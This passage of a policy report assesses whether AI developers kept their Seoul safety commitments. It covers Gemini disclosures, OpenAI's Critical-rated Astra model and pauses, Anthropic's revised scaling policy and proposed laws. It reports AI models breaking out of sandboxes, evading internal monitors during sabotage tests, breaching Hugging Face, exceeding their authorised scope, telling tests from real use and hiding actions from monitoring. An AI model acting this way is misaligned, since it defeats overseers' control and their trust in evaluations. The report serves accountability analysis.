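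Google's best defense is that commitment VIII also lacks a deadline and doesn't clearly require a separate explanation for each model, so a general account of how the company uses outside testers might be enough. But a promise that a company can put off indefinitely has little practical value. The fairest verdict is that Google acted against the purpose of commitment VIII and was arguably in breach of it until late August, while the charge that it broke commitment I is unproven. PauseAI similarly called the breach of commitment VIII explicit but said that Google had violated only the spirit of commitment I.

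The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as public access, set a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. Each request would fill a gap in the Seoul text. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that the White House promises were firmer about safety reports, which companies had first promised in 2023.

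xAI did worse than Google. When the letter came out, it had published no safety report for Grok 4, a model it had released in July. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, a tool it released in February, 22 days late, the same delay as for Google's first model card. OpenAI also declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", which may be a valid reason under Seoul's narrow definition of frontier AI. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London.

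### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

The Gemini dispute was about disclosure. The Astra case concerned a more central part of the Seoul promise, which was what a company does when a model crosses a risk threshold the company has set. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model two days later.

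OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This makes sense because a model that can attack well-protected computer systems could do so without being released, on its own or after someone steals it.

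A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

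The table compares the framework's requirements with OpenAI's account of what it did.

| Requirement | OpenAI's account | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Determine whether the model has reached the threshold | Benchmarks and expert-led tests showed that Astra had reached it | Software maintainers could confirm the flaws that OpenAI reported to them |
| Safeguards during development | Stronger isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all its activity, and an alignment test before internal use | Very little without access to OpenAI's systems |
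| Safeguards before release | Training to refuse harmful requests, automatic monitoring, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities | Users could test refusals and see who had access |
| Review by the Safety Advisory Group, with the final decision left to OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI believed the safeguards were sufficient | The decision to release, but not the reasoning behind it |

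By its own account, OpenAI did broadly what the framework required. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which is more than any company could point to at Paris. It also published some unfavourable results. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors, one of the safeguards it relied on, when testers told the model to carry out sabotage. OpenAI could have left this out if it had wanted only to reassure the public, so the rest of its account is somewhat more believable.

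It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. In a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but other safeguards would have had to stop the remaining attempts, about one in twelve. The framework passages on the Critical level set no maximum failure rate, so OpenAI could have judged a refusal rate of 85% sufficient, or 99% insufficient, without clearly departing from the text.

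OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, had a clearer rule than the current version. It allowed the company to release only models whose risk was rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to rate Astra's risk medium or lower before releasing it, and outsiders could have disputed the rating. The current version requires only a judgment that the risk is sufficiently low.

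The timing is also hard to assess. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It didn't confirm the rating until 1 September, four days after resuming the largest training run it had paused. If the stricter duty began when Astra gained the capability, OpenAI needed adequate safeguards throughout August and perhaps earlier. If it began when OpenAI confirmed the rating, the company had several weeks to prepare. Outsiders can't tell when Astra crossed the threshold or how well OpenAI was protecting it then.

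Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that summer. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring that model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company then made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself while deciding how to handle Astra. Updating a document that dated largely from 2023 was reasonable, but the company was revising its rules during their first serious test.

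None of this breached the Seoul commitments. Commitment IV allows a company to proceed if it assesses the remaining risk as below its threshold, and OpenAI made that assessment. Astra is also not a pure test of a voluntary promise, because California's Senate Bill 53 already applied to large developers.

### What external verification would require

Outsiders checking a company's conduct would have to establish facts that only the company now has. For the eleven scores of zero on weight security, an auditor would need to inspect the companies' systems and confirm who can access the weights. In Google's case, a list of who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and when each tester received it would have settled most of the dispute. For a case like Astra, a reviewer would need the internal test results, the records of how the company protected the model during training, and the advice its leaders received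 before they approved the release.

Besides having access, the reviewer must be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion, and should compare what the company did with what its framework required.

Even without an auditor, more specific disclosure would help outsiders check companies' claims. Meta said it had kept its White House promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they read the promise as covering more than public releases. Salesforce claimed credit for paying people who find security flaws, but the researchers found no evidence that the payments covered its AI systems. They recommended that companies report on each commitment, for example after six months, and pointed to a web page where Anthropic lists its promises beside the actions it says it has taken.

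By February 2026, outsiders had verified very little of the companies' conduct. State institutes had access to some models, and G42 and Anthropic had promised outside reviews of their compliance, but the *International AI Safety Report* called assessments of compliance scarce. None of these arrangements gave the public an independent finding on whether a company had followed its own framework when it released a particular model.

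## What official reports and the summits said by February 2026

Governments had not published their own verdict by the Delhi summit. The closest thing to an official verdict came from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned. It found too little evidence to say how far companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. Neither the Paris nor the Delhi summit appears to have reviewed the Seoul commitments. At Delhi, thirteen AI developers instead made new promises about data on how people use AI and about testing models in more languages.

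### How official the report is

World leaders called for the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Two of its publications deal with the safety frameworks. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a year of work on safeguards and risk management. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit.

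A team of more than 30 people writes the report. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members to an advisory panel that comments on a draft, but the writers have full discretion over the content. They make no policy recommendations, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. It is official in the sense that governments asked for it and commented on it, but none of them has to accept its conclusions.

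The published list of nominating countries includes China, India and the UK but not the United States, where developers produced almost two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024.

The report summarised research from before December 2025 and did not investigate any company itself. Some contributors had also assessed the companies elsewhere. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI was one of the three chapter leads, and Stuart Russell, who has served on every AI Safety Index panel, was a senior adviser. The report's agreement with those two assessments is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from people who had no part in them. But the listed industry reviewers include nine Seoul signatories, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so those companies could object to anything they thought unfair.

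### What the writers concluded about the frameworks

The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls companies' safety frameworks "the most detailed form of voluntary organisational risk management currently in use". It adds that they vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability, and that their effectiveness is uncertain.

The frameworks differ in scope. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. A few cover more. Nvidia's includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's includes child sexual exploitation. Unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent get less attention. Companies can leave these out without breaking the Seoul promise, which doesn't specify which risks a framework must cover.

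Thresholds are harder to compare because companies use the same words for different things. A "high" rating means no release at Meta and no deployment at Naver, while OpenAI requires safeguards and Microsoft requires further review and mitigations. Nvidia gives each model one of five risk scores. Even the top score requires only a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's own AI ethics committee. xAI bases its thresholds on scores in public tests of dangerous capabilities.

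Many thresholds also lack an explicit link to real-world harm. Bengio and colleagues explained in the November update that readers often have to infer how much risk a company accepts by looking at its planned response, such as restricting access or delaying a release.

Enforceability is the weakest of the three. According to the 2026 edition, there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. The halt commitment therefore rests on the company's own assessment.

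The writers saw a possible benefit in this variety, because it may reveal over time which approaches work best. Johnston had been more pessimistic about this at Paris. Finding out which approaches work best also requires some way to compare results, and the November update found few shared measures of how well safeguards perform in practice. Without such measures, companies could keep using different approaches for years and learn little about which is safest.

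### Evidence that some companies acted

The most favourable evidence in the two publications is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that it could help someone make biological weapons. The companies reported tighter security, controls on how people could use the models, and real-time monitoring.

This is how the frameworks are supposed to work. They rely on "if-then commitments", under which a company adds a specified protection if a model reaches a specified capability. The three companies added protections before they were certain that their models had reached the threshold, which is the cautious way to apply such a rule. This is a good sign for follow-through, but a limited one, because the companies described these measures themselves and were already among the strongest performers in the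 other assessments.

An if-then commitment can also fail when a company follows it honestly, because the company has to notice when the condition has been met. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A model might therefore appear less capable than it is, so the company would see no reason to add protections and its records would show full compliance.

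The protections may not be enough either. The November update looked at prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an input designed to get around a model's safeguards. Developers' figures showed the success rate falling, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. These figures come from general tests rather than tests of the safeguards against biological weapons, so they don't show that those safeguards are weak, but they suggest that a company could carry out every measure in its framework and still leave a good deal of risk.

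### Why so little checking had happened

Bengio and colleagues wrote that outside assessments of companies' compliance with their frameworks remained limited because most frameworks were recent, little information was public, and there were no standardised external audits.

The first reason, that the frameworks were too new to audit, was already weaker by February 2026. Most had been in place for about a year, since around the Paris summit, and companies had released many models in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first versions in 2023, so age cannot be the main reason why nobody had published a full audit of either company's framework.

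More time alone will not fix the other two problems. Developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and the 2026 edition noted that policymakers also have limited information about how developers test their models and monitor risks. The Seoul promise to share confidential details with home governments doesn't seem to have given those governments a clear view.

The report describes the auditing of AI systems and developers as a growing field with many tools, but the field lacks a common standard. Without one, the public can't easily tell how much an auditor's finding is worth.

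The report also identified an "evidence gap" on how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments, what prevents them from doing so fully, and how they use their frameworks in their wider risk management. This is the closest any official publication came to answering whether companies had kept their promises, and the answer was that nobody knew. The report cited the study of the White House commitments as a reason to expect uneven results, which is a sensible prediction but not a finding about the Seoul commitments.

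The 2026 edition could have been more direct about which companies had published frameworks, since the facts were available. It described twelve frameworks as coming from "a subset" of the companies that signed, without naming those that had published nothing. It also gave the number of signatories as sixteen, so a reader could easily conclude that twelve of the sixteen had published, when ten of the original group had.

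### No sign of a review at Paris or Delhi

The Paris summit was the natural occasion to review the frameworks, but no formal review has come to light.

Governments had turned to other subjects. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the research centre Carnegie India, described the Paris statement as focused on sustainability, human rights and inclusivity. It also counted references to AI safety in the declarations of all four summits.

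| Summit | References to AI safety |
|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 |
| Delhi, 2026 | 0 |

A word count is a crude measure because a government can address a danger under another name. Still, the trend was clearly away from reviewing any safety promise.

The UK, which had announced the Seoul commitments and kept the list of signatories, declined to sign the Paris statement. It said the text was unclear about global governance and did too little about AI's effect on national security. The United States did not sign either. Its vice president argued at the summit for more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that heavy European regulation could hold back innovation.

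Days later, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US reorganised its own institute in June. The two institutes would have been the obvious candidates to check companies' frameworks. Singh and colleagues saw the changes as a shift towards national security and innovation. The effect on the Seoul commitments is less clear, because the institutes still test whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, two of the main dangers the frameworks cover.

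At the Paris summit, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary framework for companies to report on themselves, according to *Shaping trustworthy AI*. The framework is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that began in 2023. At least 20 developers have since published reports on topics such as how they identify and reduce risks. The framework is separate from the Seoul commitments but overlaps with the transparency that companies promised there. An OECD analysis cited in the November update found that few of the 20 organisations it studied disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described worked in practice.

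The governments' joint declaration at Delhi did not mention the Seoul commitments, the companies' frameworks or the *International AI Safety Report*. Its full text, published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk". The most relevant passage recognises the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but does not name any measure or say whether companies had carried it out.

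The omission is striking because Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, had written a foreword to the 2026 report that called safety and security "critical priorities", singled out if-then commitments as a practical approach, and described the world's risk management frameworks as "still immature". The UK's AI minister expected the report to be showcased at the summit, which India was hosting. Readers of the report could therefore see the evidence gap, but the governments did not commit in the declaration to closing it.

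Officials may have discussed the frameworks in private at either summit. Those discussions could have influenced the companies, but the public would not have learned from them which companies had kept their promises.

### What companies promised at Delhi

Vaishnaw announced the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, as Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reported. The first commits companies to analysing how people use their AI systems and publishing the results as anonymised totals. The second commits them to improving how they test models in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect.

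Singh and colleagues put the number of signatories at thirteen. *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven. Seven of these had also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four are the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

The eleven companies named as joining the new commitments included seven Seoul signatories, all of which had published a safety framework. The six Seoul signatories that had published none were not among those named. Even if both unnamed companies had signed at Seoul, eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories did not join the new commitments.

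| | Seoul commitments | New Delhi commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from the most capable models | Real-world use of AI, and testing across languages and cultures |
| Main thing to publish | A safety framework | Anonymised, aggregated data on use |
| Deadline | The next summit, in Paris | The next summit, for the data on use |
| Thresholds and halting | Companies set thresholds and stop if they cannot keep risk below them | Not part of either commitment |
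| Reporting on progress | Each company decides how | Expected through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework |

Nolan called the new promises "a pair of safety commitments", but neither deals directly with severe risks. The second could still help with them, because a company that tests its safeguards only in English may not notice that a model answers a dangerous request in Hindi or Swahili that it refuses in English. But companies choose what to test, and they could fulfil the promise by measuring only how well a model translates or answers everyday questions.

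As at Seoul, the deadline is the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The named reporting channel is a modest improvement because it would put companies' progress reports in one place, though companies would still write them themselves.

### The argument over the change of emphasis

India's government argued that better information about AI's use would help countries make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The IT ministry said this would let governments increase AI's benefits while "mitigating risks associated with technological change", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. In his foreword to the safety report, Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready.

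Singh and colleagues made a broader case for the change. Earlier summits had focused on the companies and countries that build the most capable models, but most countries will only use them. Those countries need to know whether AI works in their languages, whether they can afford the computing power, and whether rules written elsewhere will entrench the lead of a few companies. A safety framework from OpenAI or Google does not address these serious concerns.

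Supporters can also point to how many governments endorsed the declaration. The embassy's copy lists 89 endorsements, and Singh and colleagues, writing in April, counted 92 countries and two international bodies. China, Russia, the UK and the United States all endorsed it. Some governments probably agreed because the declaration asked for so little. The Asia Group said that choosing non-binding frameworks made it easier for different countries to take part.

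Critics had raised similar concerns after the Paris summit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reported that some civil society groups were disappointed that the summit emphasized AI's promise at the expense of risks from frontier models. It noted that the Seoul commitments still applied to all twenty signatories, but called the future of such standards an open question as the summits' focus changed.

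Other groups welcomed parts of the Delhi result. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the promise of multilingual testing the first of its kind and credited it to years of research and advocacy, though it noted that the promise was not binding. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* praised the emphasis on real-world data but asked for standardised monitoring, with tools that would let governments, researchers and communities test and verify results.

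The two agendas are compatible. A country without a frontier developer still has hospitals and power grids that someone could use AI to attack, so it has as much reason as any other to want the Seoul promises kept. India's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing AI systems in the Global South. The declaration appears to include the same idea under the name Trusted AI Commons.

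The stronger objection to the Delhi summit is that companies could make new promises without accounting for the old ones. A short public list showing whether each signatory had published a framework would have taken little time at a five-day summit and displaced none of India's priorities.

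## What the verdicts imply for voluntary commitments

The Seoul commitments helped get companies to write safety frameworks, but by mid-2026 four leading signatories had weakened their promises to halt. Some critics think the voluntary-commitment model failed because companies earned credit for promises that nobody checked. Anthropic and others see it as a useful first stage that produced documents people could compare, criticise and copy. A third group, now including some of the companies, thinks such promises work only when law or outside auditors take them over.

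Someone could believe without contradiction that the commitments were a good first stage and that law should now replace them. The disagreement over how much the promises changed companies' behavior is harder to resolve, because it depends on what companies would have done without them.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026, four days after the Delhi summit ended. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version removes this language, as Williams and Freund explained in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

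Anthropic now divides safeguards into two lists. The first covers what it will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its current protections on models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The second covers what it recommends for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights. Some of these recommendations used to be Anthropic's own commitments.

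The old commitment always had an exception. Under the first version, from 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. As Williams and Freund see it, the starting point changed in 2026. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

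Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

1. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
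2. Governments had moved slowly on safety and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
3. One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which called security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible".

Firstpost reported that Anthropic, in a blunter statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund add that a company that must pause after crossing a threshold has a reason not to declare that it has crossed it.

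Ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a problem for every signatory, because they all promised thresholds that someone could assess. But it is a weak reason for dropping a commitment to pause. Anthropic wrote that when it was unsure, it added the safeguards as a precaution. It could have applied the same approach to pausing.

The argument from competition is stronger, because the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. But the companies knew at Seoul that they had competitors, and the halt commitment they agreed to has no exception for competition.

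It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. It announced and explained the change, as the text requires. It would break the commitment to halt only if it developed or deployed a model whose risk it could not keep below its threshold, and no public evidence shows that it has done so. But commitment IV also calls for an explicit process for such a case, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the commitments it still makes unconditionally. The new policy arguably provides less than the company promised on this point.

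Anthropic added two forms of disclosure in exchange. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its overall assessment of the danger and its reasons for going ahead. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive after studying it, particularly because they thought the reports and the roadmap would increase transparency. On balance, they also preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments it wouldn't follow. But they noted that the reports get independent review only in narrow circumstances, so the company still largely assesses itself.

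### Other companies' halt commitments

The reviewers for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the companies cited competitors' actions. The four were among six signatories that METR had credited in December 2025 with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment; the other two were Microsoft and G42.

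The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organization, and its word "voided" may be harsh for some of the changes. But the broad finding has support beyond the institute's judgment. Anthropic acknowledges its own change, and anyone can compare Meta's old promise to "stop development" with the vaguer wording that replaced it.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Each of the three companies had promised at Seoul to stop alone if it had to, but none offered to go first in 2026 or defined what would start or end a pause.

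### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI unilaterally halted some of its work in the second half of 2026. Whether each halt kept a promise depends on what led to it and whether OpenAI's framework required it.

| Decision | What came before it | Connection to OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training of models intended for release, announced on 18 August | The break-in at Hugging Face in July, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level | Partial, because a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development |
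| 11-day pause in training its most capable models, which ended on 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access in September | OpenAI's reported explanation was the incident, not a threshold |
| Shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No threshold reported |

The August pause is the strongest candidate for a kept promise, because OpenAI held back work while it strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI was also dealing with a serious security failure, which would have been a good reason to stop even without a framework.

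The September pause looks much more like a choice made after an incident. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the research model had exploited a configuration error. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The company said in a statement, carried in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that the agents had found unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. It fixed the weaknesses before resuming training.

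This work was useful and led to at least one public result, the disclosure of a flaw in a widely used data compression tool. But OpenAI decided that this incident would stop training for 11 days and what had to be true before training could start again, and an outsider could not have predicted either decision from its framework.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to how people usually imagine a halt commitment. The company apparently tested a model, disliked the result and didn't release it. The decision became public on 28 September through a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed, so much less is known about the reasoning. A company can also delay a product because customers wouldn't want one that goes beyond its instructions.

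Outsiders could only partly judge whether OpenAI's wider repairs worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one vulnerability to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

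The pauses weaken the claim that a company would fall too far behind if it stopped while its rivals continued. OpenAI stopped at least twice and remained one of the leading developers. But both pauses lasted two weeks or less, and OpenAI had particular faults to fix. They are little evidence of whether a company would stop for a year because nobody knew how to make its model safe, which is the case Anthropic was worried about.

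### Credit without checks

The view that the voluntary model failed became easier to defend after February 2026. The commentator thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all AI companies' safety promises worthless. In May, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", in a statement published in Hardin's *White House working group on AI* (2026). Axios was milder, concluding from the institute's July index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

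Several findings support the critics. Six signatories had published no framework ten months after the Paris deadline, and companies weakened their texts without clear explanations. Neither summit appears to have held anyone to account.

Some evidence also suggests that companies got credit for more than they had promised. In the LessWrong discussion of Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had cited it as the explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, wrote in the post that Anthropic had always been able to change it. But he accepted that people could easily have thought it was binding and that the company was responsible for that impression.

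This evidence consists of one person's recollection and one employee's personal view, and both concern Anthropic's policy rather than the Seoul text. They still illustrate how a company can earn trust from people who read its voluntary promise as a firm commitment, while keeping the right to act on a weaker reading.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard account from political theory to divide accountability into three conditions, which can help describe what was missing. Others must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to demand reasons, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost rates the US medical device regulator as strong on accountability because it meets all three conditions, including the power to order changes and withdraw a product.

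The Seoul commitments partly meet the first condition, because frameworks are public. They barely meet the second, because Google named the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro only when a magazine asked, and no official body was responsible for asking. They don't meet the third, apart from damage to a company's reputation.

Rost compared six ways of governing AI and called companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, although they were the mechanism in use for the most capable systems. He rated all six himself and warned that six cases are too few to establish causes.

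Voluntary commitments have not failed completely, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution. Anthropic wrote that it had developed its filters for dangerous content to comply with its own policy. The company was praising its own policy, which predates the Seoul commitments, but it is plausible that this voluntary promise changed what its engineers built.

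The most serious charge against the promises is that they made legislation less likely by reassuring governments. The history is consistent with this. In September 2023 the White House (2023) called an earlier set of company promises "an important bridge to government action", and by October 2026 Congress had still not passed a federal AI law. But CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives another explanation: a divided Congress under heavy lobbying from technology companies. The same politics could have produced both the promises and the lack of a law. Supporting the charge would require evidence that particular lawmakers dropped or softened a bill because of these commitments.

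### Documents people could use

Anthropic made the most detailed case that the promises worked as a first stage. It had hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", in which other companies would write similar policies and governments would later draw on them. It now says this partly happened. Williams and Freund agree, counting eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks. METR's aim is compatible with this view. It collects the policies in *Published company policies* and hopes that making them accessible will enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique".

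Outsiders could compare and criticise the frameworks only because companies had published them. SaferAI scored the texts and listed the passages that companies had weakened, and Johnston objected to Google's condition about other companies. Google later removed that condition, but it is unknown whether his criticism influenced the decision.

Companies could copy the weaknesses of each other's commitments as well as the strengths. By the end of 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all had wording that made some safeguards depend on their competitors. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like its Risk Reports. The number of frameworks stopped growing after March 2025, a poor result for a first stage meant to encourage the remaining companies to publish.

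It is also doubtful how much credit the Seoul summit deserves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit began, and Magic published one before signing. The Seoul promise could therefore have led at most eight of the twelve companies with a framework in December 2025 to write one. Seven of those eight seem to have published in the first three months of 2025, close to the deadline. This is good evidence that the promise affected when companies published, though some might have written a framework later anyway as European rules approached.

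Comparing signatories with companies that never signed would help show whether signing changed what companies did, but there are too few non-signatories. Among Chinese developers, signing made no visible difference. By December 2025, none of the three signatories had published a framework, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign. Nearly all the leading Western developers signed, so there is almost no one to compare them with.

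There is even less evidence on whether the Seoul commitments changed companies' conduct. An investigator would need to know what tests, security spending and release rules each company had already planned in May 2024, then compare those plans with what it did. Only the companies have such records. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed course because of the commitments or carried out its existing plans.

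### How far lawmakers built on the frameworks

A law that follows a voluntary promise may have little to do with it. The evidence of a connection varies considerably across the four main cases.

| Law | What it requires | Evidence that lawmakers drew on companies' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce severe risks, and those that sign the code keep a framework for doing so | Similar documents, and statements by Anthropic and by Williams and Freund |
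| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a framework and comply with it | Direct, in the law's own findings |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers publish a framework for catastrophic risks | Indirect, through California's law |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Safety audits from 2028 | Only the order of events |

SB 53 is the clearest case. California's legislators wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They cited both points as reasons for a legal duty. The findings concern companies' frameworks in general, including those written before Seoul, so they don't show that the summit led to the law.

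New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, presented the RAISE Act as building on California's approach. The frameworks therefore probably influenced it at second hand.

In Europe, the basic duty can't have come from Seoul. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the sixteen companies signed, and its text was already settled. The Code of Practice came later, in July 2025, and added the details. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described its safety chapter as going far beyond what companies were doing. Companies that follow it must always assess four dangers:

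- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They must also define measurable risk levels in advance and release a model only if every risk is acceptable. CSET cited recent assessments that found companies' risk management lacking to support its view of current practice. This shows that policy analysts knew of such verdicts, but not that the verdicts persuaded the code's drafters.

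The link is weakest for Illinois. An audit requirement would fill the largest gap that researchers had found in the voluntary commitments, but that doesn't prove the gap prompted it. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring attributes the recent wave of state laws partly to more powerful models and to AI agents breaking into computer systems. The break-ins of 2026 can't explain SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, but they could explain later laws even if the Seoul commitments played no part.

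California adopted the idea of a published framework more than the promise to halt. If a company's framework has no rule for halting, the state has no such rule to enforce. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. This may let the company be more ambitious in its voluntary policy without risking a fine, but it may also leave the most ambitious promises unenforceable.

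### When law or outside auditors take over

Bengio argued at Seoul that the commitments would need regulation alongside them. By late 2026, several US lawmakers and two of the leading companies backed some form of regulation.

The proposals differ in who would do the checking.

- The FRONTIER Act, which two Republican members of Congress proposed on 23 July 2026 with some Democratic support, would require large developers to have risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports it, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported.
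- Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators register with the US Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. A federal judge could then suspend the model. Companies could pay the evaluators, but not according to the result.
- Senator Maria Cantwell's plan would require independent audits before a company releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.
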